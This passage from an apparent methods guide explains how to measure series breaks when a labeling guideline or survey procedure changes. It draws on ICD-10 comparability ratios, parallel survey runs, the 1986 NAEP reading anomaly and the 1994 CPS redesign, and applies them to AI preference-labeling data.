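| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 |
| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |

The pneumonia ratio is so low because ICD-10 counts pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. When pneumonia and one of those conditions appear on the same certificate, the other condition now usually becomes the underlying cause. For Alzheimer's disease, ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, so it classified a death from "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia. ICD-10 accepts any mention of Alzheimer's. Without the study, influenza and pneumonia deaths would have seemed to fall by about 31 percent between 1998 and 1999, but nearly all of that fall came from the new classification.

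The ratio can be 1 even when deaths have changed category because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, deaths entering a category may offset deaths leaving it. Kidney cancer has 9,521 deaths under each revision and a ratio of exactly 1.0000, but the standard error is 0.0022. When the two totals are equal, the paired formula reduces to the square root of the number of changed records, divided by the total, so roughly 440 deaths must have changed category, about 220 in each direction.

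The mortality study is a cleaner case than preference labeling for two reasons. First, software is not influenced by earlier codes and generally gives the same answer when rerun, so there is little ordinary inconsistency. Second, the doctor's judgment was already on paper and only its classification changed, whereas a new guideline for raters affects the judgment itself.

Some of the study's ratios, however, partly reflected mistakes in the new instrument. For example, errors in the software's decision tables lowered the counts for viral hepatitis and tuberculosis. Motor vehicle accidents had a ratio of 0.8527 because ICD-10 requires the certificate to specify a *motor* vehicle. The United States then decided that an accident on a highway or road was enough to count, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. A trial of a new guideline can uncover such problems while they are still easy to fix, but the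 developer has to measure the shift again after a fix.

The certificates were also not a random sample. The software rejected more than 450,000 records, and NCHS had coded only 13,703 of them by hand in time for the report. The records it routinely rejects include those for rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery. Anderson and colleagues argue that leaving them out should not seriously bias most ratios, and they published no ratio for a cause if the file contained fewer than half of its deaths. Preference data has a similar risk if raters are allowed to skip hard prompts, because the remaining pairs could be the ones on which the guidelines agree.

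The deaths also came from 1996, three years before the switch. By 1998, doctors were reporting Alzheimer's-type dementia more often, and ICD-9 deaths from presenile dementia had risen from 11,877 to 15,672. On 1998 data, the Alzheimer's ratio would have been at least 1.69 instead of 1.55, because the certificates had changed even though the coding rules had not. The CDC, the public health agency that includes NCHS, also warns that a single ratio may not suit every age, race or sex group, since the groups differ in what they die of. The shift in the running example was likewise measured on one bank of pairs, and could be larger or smaller in a bank with more medical questions.

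NCHS also had to sort both sets of codes into the same categories. The old summary list combined accidents with adverse effects of medical care, while the new one separated them, so a ratio based on the two lists would have reflected the change in categories as well as the change in coding rules. A developer faces the same problem if a revision changes the response options. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged the same 612 pairs of images in two ways, by rating each image on a five-level scale and by choosing the better of the two, with ties allowed. In the raw data, all five annotators agreed on 42.4 percent of the choices but only 5.7 percent of the ratings, partly because a five-level scale offers more ways to disagree. After the researchers converted the ratings into implied choices, the gap was much smaller, with a kappa of 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306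 for implied ones.

### Overwriting the old labels

When a guideline changes partway through, many machine-learning projects have annotators correct the earlier labels to match and keep only the corrected versions. Stollenwerk gives this as standard advice. It makes sense for training, because a model learns poorly from contradictory labels. But it discards the original labels, which are needed to cross-tabulate the two guidelines when measuring a trend.

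In *PrionNER*, the annotators settled their disagreements on 70 test abstracts, then applied those decisions to the 247 training abstracts they had labeled earlier. Zhou, Newbury and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *EvidenceOutcomes* with a dataset of results from clinical trials. They labeled 500 abstracts under version 1 of their guideline, made three changes to it, and revised the labels on all 500 to fit version 2. One change concerned when the words "from baseline" belong to an outcome. They document the changes well but don't report how many labels each one altered. Cohen's kappa between annotators averaged 0.748 under version 1 and 0.738 under version 2, but those figures come from different abstracts, so the small drop is weak evidence about the effect of the guideline changes.

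Correcting old labels differs from double labeling, even if someone saves the originals. An annotator who can see the old label will mostly change what the new rule obviously affects and leave the rest. This removes much of the ordinary inconsistency in labeling, but it probably also misses labels that a fresh reading under the new guideline would have changed.

The same dataset does contain another kind of overlap. Zhou and colleagues also took 140 abstracts from EBM-NLP, an older dataset with its own guideline, and labeled them from scratch under version 2. The two sets of labels share 606 outcomes, while 650 appear only in the new set and 695 only in the old. The totals are similar, but fewer than a third of all the outcomes appear in both. A model trained on the new kind of label had an F1 score of 0.69 against the new labels for these abstracts and 0.26 against the old ones. Some of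 the mismatch comes from the annotators rather than the guidelines, because different people produced the two sets, but researchers can study the mismatch only because both sets exist.

Some revisions don't need a second round of labeling. Stollenwerk notes that a program can convert the old labels if the new guideline only merges two categories or drops one. When a revision requires fresh judgment, the developer should store each label with its guideline version, rater and date, and add new labels beside the old ones instead of replacing them. The developer can still train on only the latest version. If the developer in the running example had overwritten the 2025 labels, raters could still produce the 54 percent figure by applying the old guideline again in 2026, but nobody could recover the 50 percent figure from 2025.

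## Running the old and new procedures in parallel

Double labeling works because raters can read the same response pair twice, but survey respondents can't come fresh to the same question twice. Someone who told an interviewer on Monday that they were looking for work will remember that answer when they see the same question on a web form on Tuesday, and the interview may have changed how they think about the question. In their guide to survey transitions, van den Brakel and colleagues consider it feasible to measure the same people under both procedures when only a classification or coding rule changes, but generally not when the questionnaire or the way of collecting answers changes.

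A new labeling interface can create a similar obstacle. Suppose the developer replaces a form that displays pairs from the fixed bank with a chat window, where raters write their own prompts and compare the two responses they get. Each rater now sees different pairs, so there is no common set of items to label under both procedures. The prompts raters write may also depend on the interface.

The alternative is a parallel run, which collects data under the old and the new procedure over the same period from separate, comparable samples. The developer assigns raters at random to one of two groups, called arms, has both arms work during the same weeks, and subtracts:

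**estimated break = result in the new arm − result in the old arm**

Each answer can be treated as the sum of the person's true value, a bias from the procedure, and random error. Random assignment gives both arms the same average true value, apart from chance, and any real change during the run affects both arms alike. The random errors roughly average out, so the difference between the arms' averages is approximately the new procedure's bias minus the old one's. A parallel run cannot show which procedure is closer to the truth, because a gap of 6 points could come from old and new biases of 2 and 8 points, or of −10 and −4.

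A parallel run with two arms, one old and one new, measures only the total effect of everything that changed. To separate the effect of a new guideline from that of a new interface, the developer would need four arms, one for each combination. If the four arms are equal in size, only half the labels come from the all-old and all-new arms, so the standard error of the total effect is about 40 percent higher than in a two-arm run with the same number of labels. Van den Brakel and colleagues therefore advise running smaller experiments first to learn what each change does, then a two-arm run to measure the total effect.

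### Four premises

The gap between the arms equals the series break, apart from sampling error, if four premises hold:

1. The two arms measure comparable people and items.
2. The new procedure works in the trial as it will in normal operation.
3. Neither arm affects the other's results.
4. The break found in the trial also holds at the dates to which the developer applies it.

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but people can still leave. If raters who dislike the new guideline quit, those who remain may be more cautious than the raters in the old arm. The General Social Survey's move to the web had this problem on a larger scale, because the mode affected who answered as well as how they answered. Departures that would also occur in normal operation are part of the series break as defined earlier. But a developer who ignores them may conclude that the guideline changed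 how raters judge items when it only changed which raters stayed.

Trials also tend to differ from ordinary work. The raters may be more experienced than usual, or more careful because they know someone is studying them. The trial for the 1994 redesign of the US Current Population Survey proved a poor guide to the new survey in normal use. Van den Brakel and colleagues recommend using all of the regular field staff or a representative sample of them, training them well, and being prepared to discard data from the first weeks, when staff are still adapting. The new procedure also has to be final before the run begins. If the results prompt another edit, the estimate no longer describes the guideline that raters will use.

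The most obvious case of contamination is when one person works in both arms and mixes up the two sets of rules. It can also happen between people, for example if raters in the old arm read about the new guideline in a group chat. In surveys, the two arms may compete for the same interviewers, so that launching the new procedure lowers the quality of the old one. The gap between the arms would then partly reflect a drop in quality caused by the trial itself.

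The last premise matters most for a trend, because a run in 2026 measures the break only in 2026. A developer who uses it to adjust the 2025 figure assumes that the guideline would have had the same effect a year earlier. This assumption is hard to check and becomes more doubtful the further back the adjustment goes. One remedy is to repeat the run, which can show whether the break is growing or shrinking if the samples are large enough. Van den Brakel and colleagues report that after a 2008 redesign of the Dutch crime survey, the national statistics office ran the old design alongside the new one every year until 2012, with about 6,000 respondents a year under the old design and 19,000 under the new.

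### How many labels, and how many raters

Before starting, the developer has to decide what size of break would matter and make the run large enough to detect it. Take a shift of 3 points when about half of the choices are cautious. By the usual standard, a gap counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real shift to clear that bar 80 percent of the time, which is called having 80 percent power, it has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With n independent labels in each arm and a cautious share p, the variance of the gap is 2p(1 − p)/n. Setting the shift d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

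**labels per arm = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²**

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, each arm needs about 4,360 labels (0.5 × 7.85 / 0.0009). Detecting a shift half as large, 1.5 points, would take four times as many.

The figure of 4,360 ignores clustering by rater, which reduces precision here just as it does in double labeling. How much depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between raters. A value of 0.02 sounds negligible. At a cautious share of 50 percent, it means that raters' personal rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If each rater gives m labels, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × 0.02:

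| Labels per rater | Multiplier | Labels per arm | Raters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 5,150 | 515 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 8,650 | 173 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 21,800 | 109 |

With 50 labels per rater, the requirement roughly doubles. The number of raters in the last column cannot fall below about 87, however many labels each one gives. If raters' personal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example of separate groups, the intraclass correlation is 0.04 and the minimum rises to about 174 raters.

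A run with 1,000 labels per arm would have 80 percent power to detect a shift of 6.3 points if the labels were independent, or 8.8 points with 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.02. In the second case, it would miss the 6-point break in the running example about half the time. Having both arms label the same pairs would somewhat reduce the number of labels needed, but that isn't possible in the chat-window case.

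Randomizing single items instead would cancel the differences between raters. But raters would then switch rules from one pair to the next, which makes carry-over likely and violates the third premise. Statistics Netherlands had a milder version of this problem with interviewers. Van den Brakel and colleagues recall that when the agency began embedding experiments in its surveys in the late 1990s, field staff strongly resisted designs in which one interviewer handled more than one version, though the resistance faded as staff got used to such work. Van den Brakel and colleagues consider it easy for one interviewer to handle different advance letters but much harder to handle subtle differences in question wording, which a revised guideline more closely resembles.

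So developers will usually have to randomize raters and accept the loss of power. They can recover some of it by pairing raters with similar records, such as a similar cautious share in 2025, and randomly assigning one rater from each pair to each arm. Pairing also prevents one arm from getting most of the newcomers by chance. Where each person works in only one arm, it helps if raters don't know about the comparison, since knowing could change how they work.

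### A full split, a small trial arm or a gradual phase-in

The simplest arrangement, and the most precise for a given number of labels, divides them equally between the procedures. It also puts half of the regular output under a procedure that may not work. A small trial arm limits this risk, and a gradual phase-in starts small and grows as confidence does. The table compares the standard error of the estimated break for 10,000 independent labels and a cautious share near 50 percent:

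| Design | Share of labels under the new procedure | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full split | 50% throughout | 1.0 |
| Small trial arm | 10% throughout | 1.7 |
| Gradual phase-in | 10%, 40%, then 70%, in equal stages | 1.2 |

A small new arm is less wasteful than the table suggests when the organization would have done the old arm's work anyway. In 2005, Statistics Netherlands tested a new security survey on about 5,500 people while 52,500 were interviewed for the existing police survey. According to Van den Brakel and colleagues, the agency chose the smaller number to have 90 percent power to detect a 5-point change in satisfaction with the police. But even with an unlimited old arm, the new arm needs at least 2,180 independent labels to detect the 3-point shift above with 80 percent power.

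The parallel run also kept the old series available as a fallback. The run showed a break of about 10 percent in satisfaction with the police, and the Dutch interior ministry, one of the main users of the figures, responded by continuing the old survey in 2006.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics phased in computer-assisted interviewing among its labor force interviewers. It randomly assigned 10 percent of them to the new method in October 2003 and raised the share to 40 percent in February 2004, 70 percent in June and 100 percent in August. This limited the initial effect on the published figures and left time to deal with problems. In the Dutch travel survey of 1998, the phase-in also tested whether the field organization could cope with the new design, which depended on close telephone contact with households. For the first six months, only 1,650 of the 14,650 addresses sampled each month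 received the new version, and the number then rose gradually to 13,000. The new design achieved a response rate of more than 70 percent, compared with about 55 percent before. By the end of the year the office had seen the procedure work at nearly full scale, which makes the second premise easier to believe than a small trial would.

A phase-in needs more careful analysis, though, because most of the new arm's labels are collected late and most of the old arm's early. Pooling all the stages would mix the break with real change. If judgments moved 3 points toward caution from each stage to the next, a pooled comparison under the schedule in the table would overstate the break by 2.5 points. The developer has to compare the arms within each stage and then average the gaps, which is the method assumed in the table.

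### Six months of Dutch unemployment

In 2010 budget cuts forced Statistics Netherlands to redesign its Labour Force Survey, which interviews each household five times at quarterly intervals. Under the old design, interviewers visited every household for the first interview. Under the new one, they telephoned households with a listed number, visited the rest, and used a shorter questionnaire. The office ran the two designs in parallel for the first interview from January to June, drawing a separate sample of the regular monthly size for each. It could not afford to do the same for the later interviews, so it estimated the effect of the redesign on those with a time-series model.

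*Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities* reports a parallel run in which 19,150 households responded under the old design and 16,906 under the new one. Estimated average monthly unemployment was 475,000 under the new design, 55,000 higher than under the old. The standard error of the difference was 17,000, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 22,000 to 88,000. Without the overlap, the redesign alone would have made unemployment appear to rise by about 13 percent.

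The monthly results show why the run had to be so long. The gap was 1,000 in March and 110,000 in June, with a standard error of about 41,000 each month. A one-month run would have shown no break if held in March, or one twice as large as the average if held in June. The six gaps vary no more than expected from sampling error, so they are consistent with a constant break, but they are too imprecise to rule out one that changed considerably over the half-year.

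The fieldwork figures bear on the first premise. Among households with a listed number, 59 percent responded when an interviewer visited and 53 percent when one telephoned. Interviewers visited households without a listed number under both designs, and 47 percent responded under each. The switch to the telephone therefore probably lost some households that would have responded to a visit, and the 55,000 may reflect differences in who responded as well as in how they answered. The office could use the total to adjust the series as long as later telephone interviews lost the same kinds of household. But response under the new design was unusually low in the last two months, which may partly explain the large gap in June and makes the total a little less reliable for this purpose.

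### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-known warning against changing a test without adequate overlap is the "reading anomaly", an apparent fall in NAEP's reading scores between 1984 and 1986. Scores dropped steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds, but scores for 13-year-olds and in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen similar declines. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported at the time that officials found the drops hard to believe. They delayed the trend report while they looked for a cause. They considered the sampling, the statistical procedures and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a testing day, but none of these explained the results.

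*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out the many changes to the assessment itself, whose effect "cannot be estimated from existing data". Estimating it would have required giving the 1984 version of the test to a comparable group of students in 1986.

According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), a panel of experts appointed by the US Education Department blamed the decline in scores on changes in the test. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and asked students more background questions, which the panel thought might have hurt weaker students in particular. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued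 that the decline was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast. Both explanations were plausible, and the existing scores could not show which was right.

During the 1988 assessment, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students, a comparison it could no longer make for 1986. The analysis appeared in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), it found that reading proficiency had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Chall was therefore right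 that scores had really fallen, but the fall was small, and a recovery within two years does not fit well with a lasting change in how schools taught reading.

This late bridge relied heavily on the fourth premise, because the analysts measured the effect of the new test in 1988 and had to assume it had been about the same in 1986. They acknowledged in their report that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again withheld the 1986 scores. Two extra samples in 1986 would have cost less than two years of investigation and answered the question more directly.

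The report ended with a maxim usually credited to Albert Beaton: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. A developer could apply the same rule to new response pairs before adding them to the bank.

However, what a test measures can change even if nobody edits the test. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen repeats Zwick's example of a question about acid rain that NAEP used in four science assessments from 1978 to 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because students had learned more science.

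NAEP handled its next big revision, in 2004, differently, by randomly assigning students to the old or the revised procedures. It wanted to replace outdated reading passages, stop mixing subjects in one booklet and allow accommodations for students with disabilities and English learners. About 14,000 students took the old reading test and 24,000 the revised one. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* gives average scores on the old and revised tests of 219 and 216 at age 9, 259 and 257 at age 13, and 285 and 283 at age 17. Only the difference at age 9 was statistically significant. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, likewise notes that the two versions differed by just a few points.

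Before comparing the averages, NAEP set aside the students who had received accommodations, adjusted the scales so that the two averages were equal, and then put those students back in. The adjustment removed any overall effect of the new passages or booklets, so the small gaps of 2 or 3 points don't measure that effect. They came from testing a broader group of students. The comparison can still show whether the revisions affected some groups more than others. There were few signs of that, although 9-year-old boys scored 4 points lower on the revised reading test. To estimate a series break, a developer has to subtract one arm's result from the other's before any adjustment that makes them equal.

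## The Current Population Survey redesign: when the trial differs from normal operation

A parallel run measures the series break only if the new procedure works the same way in the trial as it will in normal operation. That condition was not met in the 1994 redesign of the US Current Population Survey (CPS). The agencies discovered this because they kept using the trial sample after the launch and switched it to the old procedure.

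The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the source of the US unemployment rate. Each month the Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 households for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A household takes part for four months, has eight months off and then returns for four more.

### New questions and new laptops

The questionnaire had barely changed since 1967. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, cite its opening question as an example of outdated wording. Interviewers asked most people whether they had spent most of last week "working or something else", but asked anyone who seemed to be a homemaker about "keeping house or something else". A woman with a few hours of paid work could easily have answered "keeping house". The new questionnaire dropped this opening, asked about any work for pay, and added a direct question about family businesses.

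Other changes made vague questions more exact. *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, by Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, reports that fewer than 20 percent of respondents understood "last week" as the Sunday-to-Saturday week the survey meant, so interviewers began giving the dates. A few definitions also changed. For example, someone due to start a job within 30 days no longer counted as unemployed unless they had also been looking for work.

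The collection mode changed at the same time. Most interviewers had used paper forms, but from January 1994 all used computers, either laptops in the field or terminals at two telephone centers. The software chose the next question and reused some of the previous month's answers. If someone was still unemployed, it added four or five weeks to the duration they had given before, instead of having the interviewer ask again.

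Cohany and colleagues explain that there was no money to put the old questionnaire on laptops and that the new one was too complex for paper. The trial could therefore measure only the combined effect of the new questions and the computers.

### A forecast of half a point

The trial was a parallel survey of about 12,000 households a month, which used the new procedure from July 1992 to December 1993 while the CPS continued with the old one. Households entered and left the sample on the same monthly pattern as in the CPS, but the sample design came from a national crime survey. The trial also had its own interviewers and supervisors. Half of the interviewers had worked on the CPS, a quarter had worked on other Census Bureau surveys, and a quarter were new, a mix chosen to match the experience of CPS interviewers in a typical year.

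In 1993 the parallel survey's unemployment rate averaged about half a percentage point higher than the CPS rate, which was just under 7 percent. The monthly gaps ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points. It looked as if the redesign would raise the published rate by half a point.

A team at the Bureau of Labor Statistics tried to refine this forecast by correcting for known differences between the trial and the future CPS. For example, the new CPS would use population totals from the 1990 census, and at first it would conduct fewer interviews from the telephone centers than the trial had. The corrections raised the forecast from 0.45 points to 0.48 for January 1994, and to 0.56 for later in the year, when the share of telephone-center interviews would match the trial's. Miller warned in *What Would the Unemployment Rate Have Been* that the team's modeling could not account for every design difference,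 and the team had not corrected for the one that turned out to matter most.

### Swapping the arms

In January 1994 the CPS switched to the new procedure, and the Census Bureau switched the parallel sample to the old one. This second phase lasted until May. Its main purpose was to show what the unemployment rate would have been without the redesign. If the new procedure raised the rate by half a point, the parallel survey's rate should now have been about half a point below the CPS rate, but it stayed higher.

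To see what this implies, call the effect of the new procedure on the unemployment rate the method effect, M. Call the amount by which the parallel survey exceeds the CPS when both use the same procedure the trial effect, T. The gap is the parallel survey's rate minus the CPS rate. Before the swap, the parallel survey had the new procedure, so M added to the gap. After the swap, the CPS had it, so M reduced the gap:

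**gap before the swap = T + M**

**gap after the swap = T − M**

Subtracting one line from the other leaves 2M, and adding them leaves 2T. Therefore:

**method effect = (gap before − gap after) / 2**

**trial effect = (gap before + gap after) / 2**

With no trial effect, the gap between the two surveys would have flipped from +M to −M in January 1994, and their lines on a chart would have crossed. With no method effect, the gap would have stayed the same. The lines for the unemployment rate didn't cross. The share of women with jobs did show the expected reversal, since it was mostly higher in the parallel survey before the swap and lower afterwards.

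Polivka and Miller estimated both effects from 20 months of data, October 1992 to May 1994. They treated each monthly figure as the sum of the true rate for that month, any trial effect, any method effect and sampling error. They also allowed for sampling errors being similar in neighboring months, because many of the same households take part in consecutive months.

The estimated method effect on the unemployment rate was 0.079 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.076. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.23, which includes zero but is well short of half a point. The trial effect was 0.41 points and statistically significant, so most of the forecast rise had come from the trial. Together, the two effects imply an average gap of 0.49 points before the swap and 0.33 after it.

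The trial's error varied by measure. For the share of women with jobs, the estimated increase from the redesign was 0.7 percentage points in the trial and 0.84 in the model, the latter equivalent to roughly 750,000 women. For men, the estimated fall was 0.6 points in the trial and 0.25 in the model. A trial effect estimated for one measure therefore can't be used to correct another measure.

### Two gaps and four unknowns

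The formulas above assume that each procedure had the same effect before and after the swap. Without that assumption, there are four unknowns, all measured relative to the old CPS: the trial effect, the effect of the new procedure in the trial, its effect in the CPS, and any change in how the old procedure worked once the parallel survey took it over. The data supply only two gaps, so the analyst has to assume the rest. Polivka and Miller considered three sets of assumptions. They published estimates only for the last set in this table, but the other figures follow from the same two gaps:

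| Assumptions | Trial effect | New procedure in the trial | New procedure in the CPS | Old procedure after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial effect, and the new procedure worked the same way throughout | 0 | +0.49 | +0.49 | +0.82 |
| No trial effect, and the old procedure worked the same way throughout | 0 | +0.49 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Both procedures worked the same way throughout | +0.41 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0 |

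All three versions fit the data equally well, so the choice depends on which assumptions are believable. If there was no trial effect, either the old questionnaire suddenly began adding 0.82 points to measured unemployment in 1994, or the new one raised measured unemployment in the trial and lowered it in the CPS. Polivka and Miller assumed instead that both procedures had worked the same way throughout, because the agencies had done everything they could to ensure this. They also tried to relax this assumption by treating the true unemployment rate as a smooth trend, but the estimates were too imprecise to use.

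Their assumption is weakest for the staff who used the old procedure after the swap. Only 26 percent of the field interviewers in the parallel survey had used the old questionnaire on the CPS, and most of the others were new hires. None of the survey's telephone-center interviewers had used it before. Many CPS interviewers had known the old form for years. If the parallel survey staff's inexperience raised the measured rate, the formula would understate the method effect by half the amount of that increase. But for the true method effect to be half a point, inexperience would have to have added about 0.84 points, twice the estimated trial effect. The original forecast would therefore still be too high even if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

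Tiller and Welch's *Predicting the National Unemployment Rate that the "Old" CPS Would Have Produced* also provided evidence from outside the parallel survey, using time-series models to extend the pre-1994 series into 1994. Polivka and Miller report that it drew on employer payroll figures and unemployment insurance claims, and that it put the redesign's effect at about 0.08 points.

The outside estimate matches 0.079 less closely than it appears to, because it includes the switch to new population weights, which by itself raised the 1993 unemployment rate by 0.10 points. Polivka and Miller removed that switch from their estimate. Subtracting 0.10 from the outside estimate leaves about −0.02, which is still close to zero and far from both 0.49 and −0.33, the effects on the CPS if there was no trial effect. This agreement is the best reason to accept their reading, because the parallel survey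 could not have influenced the outside estimate.

### Why the trial found more unemployment

Nobody has established what caused the trial effect. Polivka and Miller suggest differences in the samples or in supervision, or a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. The most specific evidence comes from focus groups, in which some supervisors said that CPS interviewers had larger caseloads than those on the parallel survey and so had less time to return to households that had not responded. Supervisors on the parallel survey also had smaller caseloads, which gave them more time to monitor the work and resolve problems in the field.

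Extra follow-up would raise the measured rate if unemployment is more common in households that take several attempts to reach. That explanation is plausible, but focus group impressions can't show how much of the 0.41 points it accounts for.

Answering under one procedure may also have affected households' later answers under the other, because both surveys kept their households when they switched. In January 1994, 88 percent of the households in each survey had already answered under the other procedure. By May, the figure for the parallel survey had fallen to 50 percent. If earlier interviews were distorting the answers, the gap in unemployment should have shrunk or changed sign as new households replaced old ones, but it did neither. Although five months of noisy data allow only a rough check, the result gave Polivka and Miller some grounds for keeping all the households in the analysis.

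### What a near-zero total can hide

A method effect of 0.08 points might suggest that researchers could ignore the redesign. For the overall unemployment rate, they more or less could. But many of the figures beneath it had large breaks. The factors below are the numbers by which Polivka and Miller multiply an old figure to make it comparable with a new one, so a factor of 1 means no break:

| Measure | 1993 level under the old procedure (%) | Factor |
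|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, ages 16 and over | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| Unemployment rate, men 65 and over | 3.2 | 1.69 |
| Re-entrants, as a share of the unemployed | 24.6 | 1.31 |
| New entrants, as a share of the unemployed | 10.0 | 0.62 |
| Out of work for 15 weeks or more, as a share of the unemployed | 34.9 | 1.17 |
| Part-time for economic reasons, as a share of the employed | 5.3 | 0.81 |

The factor of 1.69 would raise the unemployment rate of older men from 3.2 to 5.4 percent. A likely reason is that the new questionnaire let people aged 50 and over say they were retired, then asked them whether they wanted a job. Retired people had often complained about the old interview, and some interviewers may have hurried them through it or guessed their answers.

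The factor's 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 2.2. But of the 24 demographic groups that Polivka and Miller tested, the five with statistically significant breaks in unemployment were all aged 55 or over. These groups overlap, so the five results are not independent, but the pattern fits the change in the questionnaire. The overall rate hardly moved because only about 11 percent of people aged 65 and over were in the labor force. Polivka and Miller add that the redesign could begin to affect the overall rate as the population ages. The overall break might therefore grow even if the break within each age group stayed the same.

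The redesign changed the figures for re-entrants and new entrants mostly through new wording and a small change of definition. The old questionnaire counted unemployed people as new entrants if they had never held a full-time job for at least two weeks. Under the new one, any previous job was enough to make them re-entrants. The redesign raised the share of re-entrants by 7.8 points and lowered the combined share of the other four reasons for unemployment by the same amount. A researcher who found no break in the unemployment rate and then looked at the reasons might have wrongly concluded that many people had returned to the job market in January 1994.

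The same thing can happen in a bank of 1,000 response pairs. Suppose 200 are about medicine, and a new guideline raises the share of cautious choices by 12 points on those and lowers it by 3 points on the other 800. That is 24 more cautious choices on the medical pairs and 24 fewer on the rest, so the overall series break is zero. A model trained on the new labels could still become noticeably more cautious about medicine.

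### A pilot team is not the workforce

A developer trying out a guideline may well give it to a small, hand-picked team with more experience and more time per item than ordinary raters. The team may also be able to ask the people who wrote the guideline what a sentence means. These differences can create a trial effect.

Suppose the pilot team uses the new guideline while the production raters, who do the regular labeling, use the old one. Then the two groups swap:

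| | Pilot team, cautious share (%) | Production raters, cautious share (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 64 (new guideline) | 54 (old guideline) | +10 |
| After the swap | 58 (old guideline) | 60 (new guideline) | −2 |

Without the swap, the developer would put the series break at 10 points, enough to explain the entire rise from 50 percent in 2025 to 60 percent in 2026, and would conclude that nothing else had changed. With the swap, the method effect is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points, and the trial effect is (10 − 2)/2 = 4 points. The guideline explains 6 points of the rise, as it did under double labeling. The pilot team's tendency toward caution explains the rest of the 10-point gap.

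If the labels are independent and the two phases are the same size, the swap gives the same precision as an ordinary parallel run with the same total number of labels. In practice, it can be more precise if the same people stay in each group, because their stable personal leanings then become part of the trial effect instead of staying in the method effect, as they do in an ordinary parallel run.

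The drawback is carry-over, since the pilot team has to return to the old guideline after learning the new one. If this makes its labels 2 points too cautious after the swap, the second gap is 0 instead of −2. The estimated method effect then falls from 6 to 5, and the estimated trial effect rises from 4 to 5. The developer can look for carry-over as Polivka and Miller did, by checking whether the gap changes in the weeks after the swap. However, people who keep applying the new standard without noticing may not drift back, so the gap could look steady despite carry-over.

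The second gap exists only once the production raters have adopted the new guideline, so the developer gets the result after the launch. The developer can still use it to correct the trend, but it comes too late to inform the decision to adopt the guideline. It therefore helps to keep the trial effect small from the start by choosing the pilot team at random from the production raters and keeping their usual quotas and supervisors. The swap can then measure any remaining effect, such as that of raters knowing they are being watched.

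### The next redesign, in 2026

The CPS is now preparing for another change of instrument. The Government Accountability Office reports in *Federal Statistics* (2026) that the survey's response rate fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2025. BLS and the Census Bureau hope to slow the decline and save money by letting households answer online.

In its April 2026 *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) proposed a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months, nearly four times the size of the one before the 1994 redesign. With two months of data, it could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the unemployment rate. The web form would enter the official survey in the third year. BLS and the Census Bureau estimate the whole plan would cost about $60 million a year.

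The work so far has been much smaller in scale. A 2025 field test covered 8,000 new respondents and 8,000 who had recently finished their time in the CPS. According to the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2026 Field Test*, a second test would cover 18,000 cases, cost about $2.5 million and mainly help the agency decide how to contact people and manage the workload. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that neither agency has yet run a test large enough to measure mode effects, the differences between the answers the same people would give online and to an interviewer.

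Funding is the main obstacle. The Census Bureau receives $4.4 million a year for the modernization. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, senators requested $20 million for it in fiscal year 2027, a third of the estimated annual cost. The web option is scheduled to start in 2027, but GAO reports that funding constraints, staff cuts and the 2025 government shutdown have limited field tests and may delay full implementation. An 18-month parallel survey could not have finished before late 2027 even if it had begun as soon as BLS proposed it. The agencies scheduled public updates for October 29, 2026, at an event announced in Brookings' *Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), and for November 10, at a webinar announced by the Census Bureau (2026).

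The swap and the analysis that followed reassured users that changes in the published figures after January 1994 were economic. In its proposal, BLS credits the earlier parallel survey with this reassurance, which is too generous to the original 18-month trial. The trial's results implied a half-point break in the unemployment rate, most of which never appeared. BLS later added a note to the article by Cohany and colleagues, warning that some of the initial estimates were inaccurate.

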